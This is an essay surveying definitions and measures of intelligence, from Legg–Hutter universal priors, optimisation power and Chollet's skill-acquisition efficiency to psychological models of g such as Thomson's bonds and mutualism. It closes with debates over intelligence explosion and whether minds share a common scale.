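A universal prior is a set of weights that gives every computable environment some share. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a universal prior can badly distort the ranking. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, they put nearly all the weight on an environment that works normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Under a suitable prior of this kind, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

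If AIXI starts with the same prior, it does nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one until AIXI acts. This version of AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

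Without the weights, agents could not be ranked across all computable environments. One agent dominates another if it earns at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across this whole class. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, then for either agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes what the other does.

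Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of machine can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents if the machines are simple. This is plausible for limited sets of tasks. For example, an agent that earned 0.9 in all three toy environments would beat both A and B on either machine. But the expectation depends on excluding strange machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory rule for excluding such machines. An attempt in 2010 to derive the natural machines mathematically failed, and requiring short translators to and from a standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

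Alexander and colleagues study a more promising restriction, which requires that swapping rewards and punishments reverse an agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards would then score exactly zero, so doing nothing could no longer earn a score near the top. This rules out some absurd measures but doesn't single out one machine. Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more, which according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) alleviates its failure to learn the best behaviour. This improves the agent, but the scale still depends just as much on the choice of machine.

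Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training systems on as much varied data as possible, and mention the option of limiting the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. The limited measure would be more useful, but people would have to decide which tasks to include.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Critics of general intelligence often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which also came up when the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that, under these theorems, all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems of a given type, if every problem is given equal weight.

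For example, suppose a learner sees the first two of three yes-or-no answers and has to predict the third. Whatever the first two are, one possible sequence ends in yes and one ends in no, so every prediction rule is right for exactly four of the eight sequences. Always repeating the second answer does no better than always predicting its opposite.

The result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. Suppose instead that the two simplest, all yes and all no, each have a probability of one quarter, and the other six share the remaining half equally. Predicting a repeat is then right two thirds of the time, and predicting a change is right one third of the time. The 2011 paper proves a general version of this, in which weights based on Occam's razor allow some algorithms to do better than others. The algorithms that do very well on all structured problems are computable only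 in the limit, so they are not practical programs.

The real world is much more structured than it would be if all possible data were equally likely, in which case nearly all of it would be patternless noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems "misguided" for real situations. It also acknowledges a circularity, since the evidence that the world will stay structured is that it has been so far. That problem applies to all learning from experience, so it gives no special reason to doubt general intelligence.

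So the theorems show that one learner can be better than another only relative to an assumption about which problems are likely. The Legg–Hutter formula puts this assumption in its weights. The theorems don't show that general ability is impossible.

### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent's optimisation power by the share of all possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The power, in bits, is the number of times one must halve the full set of outcomes to get down to that share. If an agent achieves the 32nd best of 1,024 outcomes, the share is one in 32 and the power is 5 bits. A one-in-a-million result corresponds to about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result to about 40.

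The calculation uses only the order of the outcomes, much as an IQ uses only the order of raw scores. It also requires knowing what the agent wants and how to count outcomes. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the figure depends mostly on the size of the problem, since a switch with two settings can never yield more than 1 bit, however clever the agent operating it. They also objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the agent needed, and one reader asked what distinguishes it from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals.

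Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with bits in a single domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and has suggested dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it uses. Someone maximising this quantity would want a system that reaches highly preferred outcomes in many domains with few resources. Legg and Hutter explicitly leave computational resources out of their definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would treat its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent.

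Optimisation power is easy to calculate when someone can list and rank every outcome. Yudkowsky accepts that it can't be calculated exactly for the vast majority of real problems and treats the measure as an ideal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, compares the agent's results with a default, such as what would happen if the agent did not act. The number of bits then depends on the default, so changing the default could change which of two agents scores higher.

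### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measures of performance miss the point, because developers can buy performance with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are what the system knows before training. For each task, his formula is roughly:

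value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The final score is an average over the chosen tasks. A task's value is how much someone cares about it. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution is missing from both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If the system and the program already supply the whole solution, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score. Priors measure how much relevant information the system had at the start, and experience measures how much it received during training. Irrelevant or repeated information doesn't count against a learner that has already absorbed what it needs.

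Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first needs an experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Their ratios are 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task. Unlike IQ, the formula has a true zero, so "twice" has a meaning. But that meaning depends on the tasks and the values someone has placed on them. It also depends on a reference machine, because Chollet measures information by the length of programs.

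Chollet criticises Legg and Hutter for seeking a universal scale. He argues that human intelligence is general only within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer rules at finding the longest route. Chollet would compare two systems only if they can learn the same tasks to the same level and start with similar knowledge. This allows a single number for humans and human-like machines, but not for every possible mind.

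A developer who maximised Chollet's quantity would look for systems that learn unfamiliar tasks from very little. The exact quantity is not computable, since it also relies on shortest programs, so Chollet proposed a benchmark of puzzles that people can solve without special practice. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), places a system in environments it has not seen before and compares the number of actions it needs to solve them with the number humans need. This action count is a single number that anyone can calculate, but it leaves out computing cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on these benchmarks differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

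Counting actions is practical, but good results could reflect only a talent for these puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this concern about the whole approach. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of learning efficiently. The doubt seems justified, since a system that learns slowly but eventually cures diseases is arguably intelligent too.

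### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs, instead of intelligence. They separate this goal from two assumptions that often accompany it: that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that a real inner property explains success. One can average a model's performance over a range of tasks without making either assumption. This is right, because a number can summarise ability without there being a single cause behind it.

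Their evidence against intelligence benchmarks is weaker. They found that models' results on Chollet's puzzles did not closely match the models' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. But voters may prefer an answer for its style, so a mismatch with their votes is little evidence that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. They therefore plot each model's success rate against task difficulty and calculate how widely its successes spread along the difficulty scale. They define generality as 1 divided by this spread, so a model's generality is high if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and stop abruptly above a certain difficulty.

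Anyone can estimate this figure after choosing the tasks and a measure of difficulty, but it would be a bad target to maximise. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 4. By this formula, the weaker model is eight times as general, because its successes cover a smaller range of difficulty. The figure is useful only alongside a second number for how difficult a task the model can handle.

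## The view that the general factor arises from many interacting abilities

Definitions that set human test scores aside don't explain why those scores correlate. A single cause, such as the efficient nerve cells Jensen had in mind, could explain the correlations, but psychologists have worked out several ways they could arise without one. Different tests might draw on many of the same small mental parts, or separate abilities might help one another grow during childhood. Which explanation is right matters for raising intelligence, because each predicts a different effect on a person's other abilities when one of them improves.

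### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that scores with overlapping ingredients can correlate in the orderly pattern that Spearman had attributed to a general factor. Thomson later proposed that the mind contains very many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. He never said exactly what a bond is. It could be an inherited gene, a piece of information or a habit of thought.

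Suppose there are 1,000 bonds whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each of the four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, digit memory and shape rotation) uses a random 500 of them. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the bonds it uses. Any two tests share about 250 bonds, because each bond in one has an even chance of being in the other. The shared bonds account for half the variance of each score, so the two scores correlate about 0.5. Since this holds for every pair, the table of correlations is the same as one that a single general factor would produce. About 60 bonds would happen to be in all four tests. If there were twenty tests, there would almost certainly be no bond common to all of them, but the correlations would still be about 0.5.

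The tests can use different shares of the bonds. If one uses 80 percent and another uses 20 percent, their correlation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Thomson called a test's share its "richness", and richer tests have higher loadings on the general factor.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, thinks that Thomson merely cut Spearman's general ability into small pieces and renamed the loadings. The arithmetic partly supports this. The total of a person's 1,000 bonds correlates 0.71 with each test, which is the loading that factor analysis finds for the same table. Among people with the same total, the correlations between tests would average zero. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares an updated bonds model with Spearman's, concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable even though they imply very different things about the brain.

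The models still differ on what it would take to raise the total. On Spearman's view, there might be one thing to improve. In the bonds model, two people can have equal totals with different bonds, and no single bond matters much. To raise someone's total by one standard deviation, a teacher or a drug would have to strengthen about 32 bonds by a standard deviation each, or all 1,000 by a small amount.

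Tredoux's better objection is that the bonds model doesn't explain how anyone solves a problem. A hard problem usually requires several steps in the right order, and adding more bonds doesn't put the steps in order. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises other objections from Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although losing widely used bonds should weaken many.

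Under the sampling model, tests correlate only because they use the same elements, so purer tests that each measured one element would not correlate. This prediction is testable in principle, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that such pure tests seem impossible to make.

The size of the general factor does little to help decide whether it arises from many interacting abilities. In *g a statistical myth*, Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations for five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance, about as much as g does in real test batteries. But random tables can include correlations much higher than those between real mental tests. When Shalizi kept every correlation below 0.5, the average fell to 29 percent.

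### Process overlap theory

Thomson gave every bond an equal chance of being in any test, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, drops this assumption. It divides mental processes into general ones, which many kinds of test require, and specific ones, which matter only for one kind of material, such as verbal or spatial. The general processes are mainly the executive processes of working memory, such as keeping information in mind and directing attention. Tests correlate because many of them require the same general processes, but no single process is necessary for every test. On this theory g is formative, meaning that it is a consequence of test performance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

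The theory also treats general processes as bottlenecks. A person can make up for weakness in one specific process with strength in another of the same kind, as when someone works out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its parts. But *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that general processes can't compensate for one another in this way, so a task requires a certain level of each.

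For example, suppose a puzzle has two steps, remembering all the clues and ignoring a misleading one. Someone who manages the memory step 90 percent of the time and the attention step 50 percent of the time will solve 45 percent of such puzzles, if success at one step doesn't affect the other. Perfecting this person's memory would raise the figure only to 50 percent, while perfecting their attention would raise it to 90. Someone with the opposite weakness would gain more from improving their memory. So two people with the same score may need different help, and you can't tell from the score alone which kind each person needs.

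Process overlap theory allows for broad improvement more readily than Thomson's model does. If poor attention holds a person back on dozens of tests, then better attention should raise those scores, even if the brain has no general factor. The theory leaves open whether training can improve such a process.

### The mutualism model

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that abilities are separate at first and become correlated as a child develops. They illustrate the idea with lakes. Researchers who measured the water quality, plant life and fish of many small lakes might find that all the measures correlated positively. They would not need to look for a general factor of lake quality, because ecologists already know that the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Clear water helps plants grow, for instance, and many such interactions could produce a general factor.

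Abilities may help one another too. A better short-term memory helps a child work out better strategies, and better strategies allow the child to use memory more efficiently. Reasoning helps a child guess what new words mean, and words help with reasoning. The mutualism model adapts equations that biologists use for species that benefit one another. Each ability starts low, grows quickly and then levels off. It has its own limit, the level it would reach without help, which might depend on the size or speed of the relevant part of the brain. Couplings are numbers that specify how much each ability helps each of the others. Once growth stops, the level of each ability is given by a simple equation:

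xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is its limit, and Mᵢⱼ is the coupling from ability j to ability i. Each ability therefore ends at its own limit plus the weighted contributions of all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit independently, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. The final abilities didn't correlate when all couplings were zero, but when every coupling was 0.05, they correlated at close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. When the researchers set the couplings back to zero and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a common cause would, the results looked almost the same as those with couplings of 0.05.

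A coupling of 0.05 is small, but fifteen others raise each ability. The average limit in the simulation was 3, and the equation above gives an average final ability of 12. With only four abilities, each coupling would have to be about 0.16 to produce correlations of 0.5. So independent limits with couplings of about 0.16 would also produce the table for the four tests.

People in the simulation differ in their overall level because some have higher limits on average, and the couplings spread this advantage. But they can reach the same level for different reasons. One person may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, another for language, and a third may have no very low limits. If the model is right, a search for a single biological property that makes people intelligent will fail.

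The couplings need not be equal or even positive. When van der Maas and colleagues varied them at random around 0.05, so that up to about a fifth were negative, the average correlation between abilities hardly changed, but the correlations became more uneven and took more factors to describe. Setting the couplings at 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups produced four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

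Savi and colleagues (2019) apply the network idea to single pieces of knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes their theory as treating intelligence as a growing network of densely connected facts and procedures. For example, a child who knows that 3 × 4 is 12 will find it easier to learn that 12 ÷ 4 is 3, and a child who knows both is better prepared for fractions. In a network like this, intelligence consists of what the person has learned and how the pieces connect, rather than being a separate thing that does the learning.

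### Two abilities worked through

The simplest case has two abilities with limits of 1. If each helps the other with a coupling of 0.3, both settle at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. Raising the first limit by 0.1 directly raises the first ability by 0.1. The second ability then gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which gives the first another 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, and so on in smaller steps. The result is different with a coupling of −0.3, where each ability hinders the other.

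| | Coupling 0.3 | Coupling −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of both abilities before the change | 1.429 | 0.769 |
| First ability after its limit rises by 0.1 | 1.538 | 0.879 |
| Second ability after the change | 1.462 | 0.736 |
| Gain in the first ability | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Change in the second ability | 0.033 | −0.033 |

The first ability gains 0.11 whether the coupling is positive or negative, so a researcher who tested only that ability could not tell the two cases apart. The second ability rises by 0.033 if the coupling is positive and falls by the same amount if it is negative, so the sum of the two abilities rises by 0.143 with positive coupling but only 0.077 with negative coupling.

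The mutualism model predicts that improving one ability also improves the others, but by much less. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one ability by a standard deviation would raise that ability by about 13 points on a scale like that of IQ and each of the other fifteen by about 2. If a common cause produced the same correlations, raising it by a standard deviation would add about 11 points to every ability.

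In this model, an intervention produces a lasting improvement only if it changes a limit or a coupling, because the final levels of the abilities depend on the limits and couplings and not on the starting levels. Better nutrition might raise a limit, and a child who learns to use reading to study other subjects changes a coupling. If a child's practice raises an ability above its final level without changing a limit or a coupling, the model predicts that the ability will decline again after the practice stops.

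The loadings on g don't show where to intervene, either. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one network in which a single ability strongly helped all the others, and another in which all the others strongly helped that ability. That ability had the highest loading in both networks, but improving it would benefit the other abilities in the first and do very little for them in the second. This is a further problem for Jensen's idea of judging an intervention by whether the biggest gains come on the tests with the highest loadings.

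### Evidence that could separate the models

Several models can produce the same correlations at a single point in time, so some researchers follow the same people over time. If abilities help one another, then among children who start at the same level of reasoning, those with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning. Good reasoners should also gain more in vocabulary.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested whether each ability predicts gains in the other among adolescents and young adults. People one standard deviation higher in vocabulary had gains in reasoning about 0.20 standard deviations larger, and the effect of reasoning on gains in vocabulary was about 0.16. A replication, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found effects of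 0.33 and 0.45 over two successive periods for vocabulary on reasoning, and 0.22 and 0.28 for reasoning on vocabulary. Only vocabulary's effect on reasoning was larger than in the first study by clearly more than chance differences between the samples would explain.

*Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* followed children from age 7 to 13, some of whom had a language disorder. It measured reasoning by having them copy patterns with blocks. A model in which vocabulary and reasoning each helped the other fitted better than models in which only one helped the other. The couplings were between 0.13 and 0.28. Mutualism also predicts that couplings weaken as children get older, and the difference between young children and adolescents fits this prediction.

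These results agree with mutualism, but they don't rule out a common cause. Reasoning tests are imperfect measures of g, so a child's vocabulary score provides extra information about that child's g. If children with higher g also learn faster, vocabulary will predict later gains in reasoning even if knowing more words doesn't improve reasoning. Good schools or attentive parents could produce the same pattern. In the replication with young children, gains in the two abilities also correlated about 0.30 after the researchers allowed for the couplings, so something else was affecting both. An experiment would be more convincing. If researchers taught vocabulary to a random half of a group and that half later improved more in reasoning, g could not explain the difference unless the teaching had raised g.

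Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that a strong general factor in infancy, before abilities have had time to help one another, would also count against their model. They cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months in which correlations between tests were much lower than in older children, and a classic 1949 study in which test scores before the age of 3 had almost no relation to scores at 18. Both findings fit the model, but tests for infants measure very different things from tests for adults, so low correlations are not surprising under any theory. They also suggest that finding a biological property that correlates perfectly with g would refute the model, but nobody has found one.

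The genetic evidence is harder for mutualism to explain. In the simulated network of 16 abilities, a gene that raised the limit on only one ability would affect that ability six times as much as any other. A common cause would instead affect each ability in proportion to its loading on the general factor. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear departure from that proportional pattern in 27 of the 30 stretches of DNA linked to their genetic general factor. Their study could have missed some unevenness, but it was less likely to miss a ratio as large as six to one. Perhaps many genes affect several limits at once.

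Tests with high loadings on g tend to be more heritable. The model proposed by van der Maas and colleagues reproduces this only if the genetic influences on the limits on different abilities correlate slightly, by between 0.01 and 0.09. They acknowledge that correlated limits undermine the idea of the model, since a common cause would produce them. It seems most likely that a full explanation will need common causes, overlapping processes and mutual help together, which they consider quite possible.

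### Trade-offs between abilities

If many interacting parts produce general intelligence, improving one part could cause changes in others that undo some of the benefit. Van der Maas and colleagues give lakes as an example. Fertiliser is the most probable cause of cloudy water, but removing most of the fish sometimes clears a lake better than reducing fertiliser. Someone who knew only which measures correlated with clear water could easily change the wrong thing.

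Abilities can also compete. Time spent becoming an expert at chess is not available for learning the violin, and two mental functions may need the same brain tissue. Such trade-offs can be common despite the positive manifold, because abilities can correlate positively across people and still compete within each person. Household spending follows the same pattern. People who spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars, because some people have higher incomes, but for one household with a fixed income, a bigger mortgage leaves less for a car.

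*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) treats the trade-offs as a reason for hope as well as caution. It suggests that a stronger capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having today even if it left less of the brain's cortex for smell, planning movements or navigating by landmarks. Stimulant drugs such as amphetamine can help people concentrate for long periods, but they somewhat reduce relaxed, wandering thought and awareness of surroundings. A hunter-gatherer who had to watch for predators might have been worse off with such a mind, while an office worker may be better off. Such changes make the ability profile better suited to modern life, but the new profile does not dominate the old one, because some abilities get worse.

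### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg observe that interventions in complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. They raise a more general question about any proposed change to the human brain: if it would be such an improvement, why didn't people evolve that way already? The EA Forum's entry on the idea says that having no answer creates a presumption against the change. It doesn't prove that the change would fail.

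Suppose a drug company claims that a pill can improve memory with no side effects. Good memory must have helped people find food and remember enemies. If the body could have made a similar substance with little drawback, that ability had a very long time to evolve. Most likely, the pill doesn't work well or has a drawback that the company hasn't noticed. When researchers bred guppies for larger brains, for instance, the fish also had smaller guts and fewer young.

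Bostrom and colleagues describe three kinds of good answer to the challenge. The first is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or about 60 percent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have led to starvation. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, since a mother who walked upright could not have very wide hips. Many people now have more food than they need, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. A treatment that slightly increased brain growth before birth, or prolonged it during infancy, might therefore be beneficial today, though it would once have been dangerous.

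This is a strong reply to the claim that evolution has already made the brain as good as it can be, but it applies only to drawbacks that people understand. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. Plentiful food removes a drawback of growing a larger brain, but that doesn't mean the larger brain would be better at everything.

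Another answer is that evolution could not have produced the change. Natural selection works through small steps that each have to be useful, or at least not too harmful, so it can't select in advance for ten genetic changes that are beneficial only in combination, and it could not have made silicon chips. Even a useful mutation takes a long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that one with a 0.1 percent advantage would need 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, which for humans is over 200,000 years. Reading and formal mathematics are far too recent for natural selection to have adapted the brain to them in any detail.

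Some genes are beneficial at one age and harmful at another. A variant of the APOE gene increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease in later life, but it reduces childhood diarrhoea and may help protect the developing nervous system. Evolution has not separated these effects, but a future treatment might do so by keeping the variant active in childhood and silencing it later.

The remaining kind of answer is that people want things evolution did not favour. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and being good at philosophy may not be one of them. This makes contraception an easy case, since it would make no sense for evolution to have supplied it. The answer is weaker for general problem-solving ability, which must often have helped people survive.

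The challenge is a weak objection to attempts to improve AI systems, which did not evolve and whose size is not limited by the birth canal. It also doesn't support the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, because it requires a separate explanation for each proposed change, and a good explanation for one change is no reason to expect the next to succeed.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

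Chollet applied the argument about interconnected systems to AI in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a civilisation's stock of knowledge and tools, so improving the brain alone can't increase it without limit. He compared this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. His examples included a human brain in the body of an octopus, which might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company, who don't learn to speak.

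Chollet also argued that if the brain mattered most, people with very high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, and they don't. He said that self-reinforcing improvement is already common and doesn't lead to runaway growth. For example, better science leads to better instruments and more science, yet physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Even within a brain, smarter parts would be harder to coordinate.

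That December, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment and have brains with parts that need coordinating, yet human brains became capable of much more. This is a good reply to any claim that interconnection by itself prevents large gains. It is less effective against the claim that gains come slowly, since the change from ape to human took millions of years and affected the body, childhood and social life along with the brain.

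MIRI also doubts that the most intelligent people reveal much about the limits of intelligence. All humans have brains of nearly the same design and size, so even the brain of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, differed only slightly from other people's. A machine could be far larger and faster than any brain. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human. It did this without drawing on the centuries of human play that Chollet's view would make essential.

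Go, however, has fixed rules that a computer can simulate exactly, so the program had all the experience it needed. A system that designs drugs has to wait for experiments on cells and patients. This need for slow experiments is a real difference between the two cases, though MIRI sees no sharp distinction. Chollet's appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems was a weaker argument, and the computer scientist Aaronson dismissed it at the time as unpromising. Chollet's remark that AI systems were all extremely specialised is out of date, since a single language model can now write programs, translate and do mathematics.

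MIRI imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who have ordinary computers, and guesses that research might go 50 times faster. That would require everything except thinking to take up less than 2 percent of the time research takes now. If waiting for computers took up half the time, research could not even go twice as fast, however quick the thinking became. MIRI expects the faster researchers to get around part of this problem by choosing smaller experiments. Chollet, by contrast, thought that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which is hard to believe because the work requires so much thought.

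MIRI argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. Its main example is the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people replaced or increased whatever was in short supply. This growth refutes Chollet's statement that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. But it doesn't show that improving one component is enough, because economies grew through combined changes in machinery, energy, schooling and institutions.

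In the mutualism model, small changes in the strength of the interactions can have large effects. With 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05, each ability ends at four times the limit it would reach alone. With couplings of 0.065 it ends at 40 times that limit, and at about 0.067 the abilities grow without bound. Van der Maas and colleagues rule out such values as unrealistic for human minds, and growth in people does level off. The history of physics and the growth of the world economy don't reveal how strong the couplings are in AI systems that help design their successors, or whether those couplings will weaken as the systems improve.

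## The view that different minds share no common scale, and the reply that none is needed

Even if g had a single biological cause in people, this would not provide a scale for comparing a person with an octopus or a language model. Pluralists about intelligence believe that no such scale exists. Some conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, so nobody needs to worry about machines becoming smarter than humans. Their critics mostly accept that there is no scale but reject the conclusion.

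### Kelly's case against the ladder

In his 2017 essay, Kelly compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of life, which put fish below mammals and mammals below people. Evolution has no such ladder, because the ancestors of every living species, including cockroaches, have been reproducing for equally long. In The Technium, Kelly asks how to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and answers that there is no scientific evidence for any order. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at most other things.

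Kelly also argues that designers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised mind. Machines as a class have long run faster, lifted more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He predicts the same for AI, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better".

This prediction doesn't follow from the lack of a ladder. The eight animals are hard to rank because each is better than the others at something, but that doesn't mean every possible mind would be worse than people at something. The point about trade-offs is stronger, but trade-offs apply within a given budget and level of technology. A modern laptop is faster and lighter than one from 1996 and stores more, even though its designers had to balance speed against weight.

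Soon after Kelly's essay appeared, a writer for The New Atlantis used it to predict that the commitment to general intelligence would hold AI research back. The opposite has happened, and the most capable systems of recent years are large models trained on text about almost everything.

### Davis on fast growth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that machines could soon far surpass people, using equations that treat intelligence as one number that grows. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) questions this treatment. He expects Bostrom to call it a simplification, but thinks the argument depends on it, because without it there is much less reason to expect a quick move from human to superhuman intelligence. A growth equation describes how fast a quantity rises from its present level. If intelligence consists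 of many abilities, there is no single quantity to put in the equation, and one has to work out which abilities improve which others.

Davis accepts that processing speed and memory are real quantities, but says nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. A machine that runs ten times as fast only saves time, because the slower machine could eventually do the same work. He also doubts that greater intelligence always brings greater power. Bostrom compares a future machine's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant's advantage over a mouse.

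MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that the single number is not essential. It quotes Chalmers's version of the argument, which never mentions intelligence. In that version, if systems with greater programming ability can create systems with still greater programming ability, and programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, these abilities should all grow together. MIRI adds that saving time can matter enormously, since a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

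Chalmers's version works without a scale, but it also has to assume that gains in programming carry over to other abilities. If each generation of machines is 10 percent better at programming than the last but only 2.5 percent better at persuading people, then after 49 generations programming ability will have grown more than a hundredfold and persuasion only about 3.4-fold. MIRI lists as an open question whether other abilities would lag far behind. So Davis was right that the argument needs more support if intelligence is not one number, though it can still be stated and might still be correct.

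MIRI also agrees with Davis about the limits of a single score. It quotes Bostrom's remark that if people learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, they would have no idea what it could do. The AI might just have a collection of tricks for solving test questions.

### Strange intelligence and Crane's objection

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. But they hold that any weighting of those goals and environments is arbitrary. They imagine someone listing every type of mental task, giving each a weight and calculating that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. In their view, there will always be an equally plausible set of choices that gives a very different answer.

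Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far beyond any person's with mistakes almost no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that a system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a model's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the other abilities that usually go with a high IQ in people.

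The philosopher Tim Crane objects to the scale for a different reason. In an interview for Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), he says that "intelligent" is a word for evaluating thoughts and actions, like "moral" or "rational". People can think intelligently or unintelligently, and can be clever about mathematics or about other people's feelings. Scientists can study the abilities involved, but Crane doesn't think there is a hidden thing called intelligence for them to discover. He therefore rejects any scale with David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

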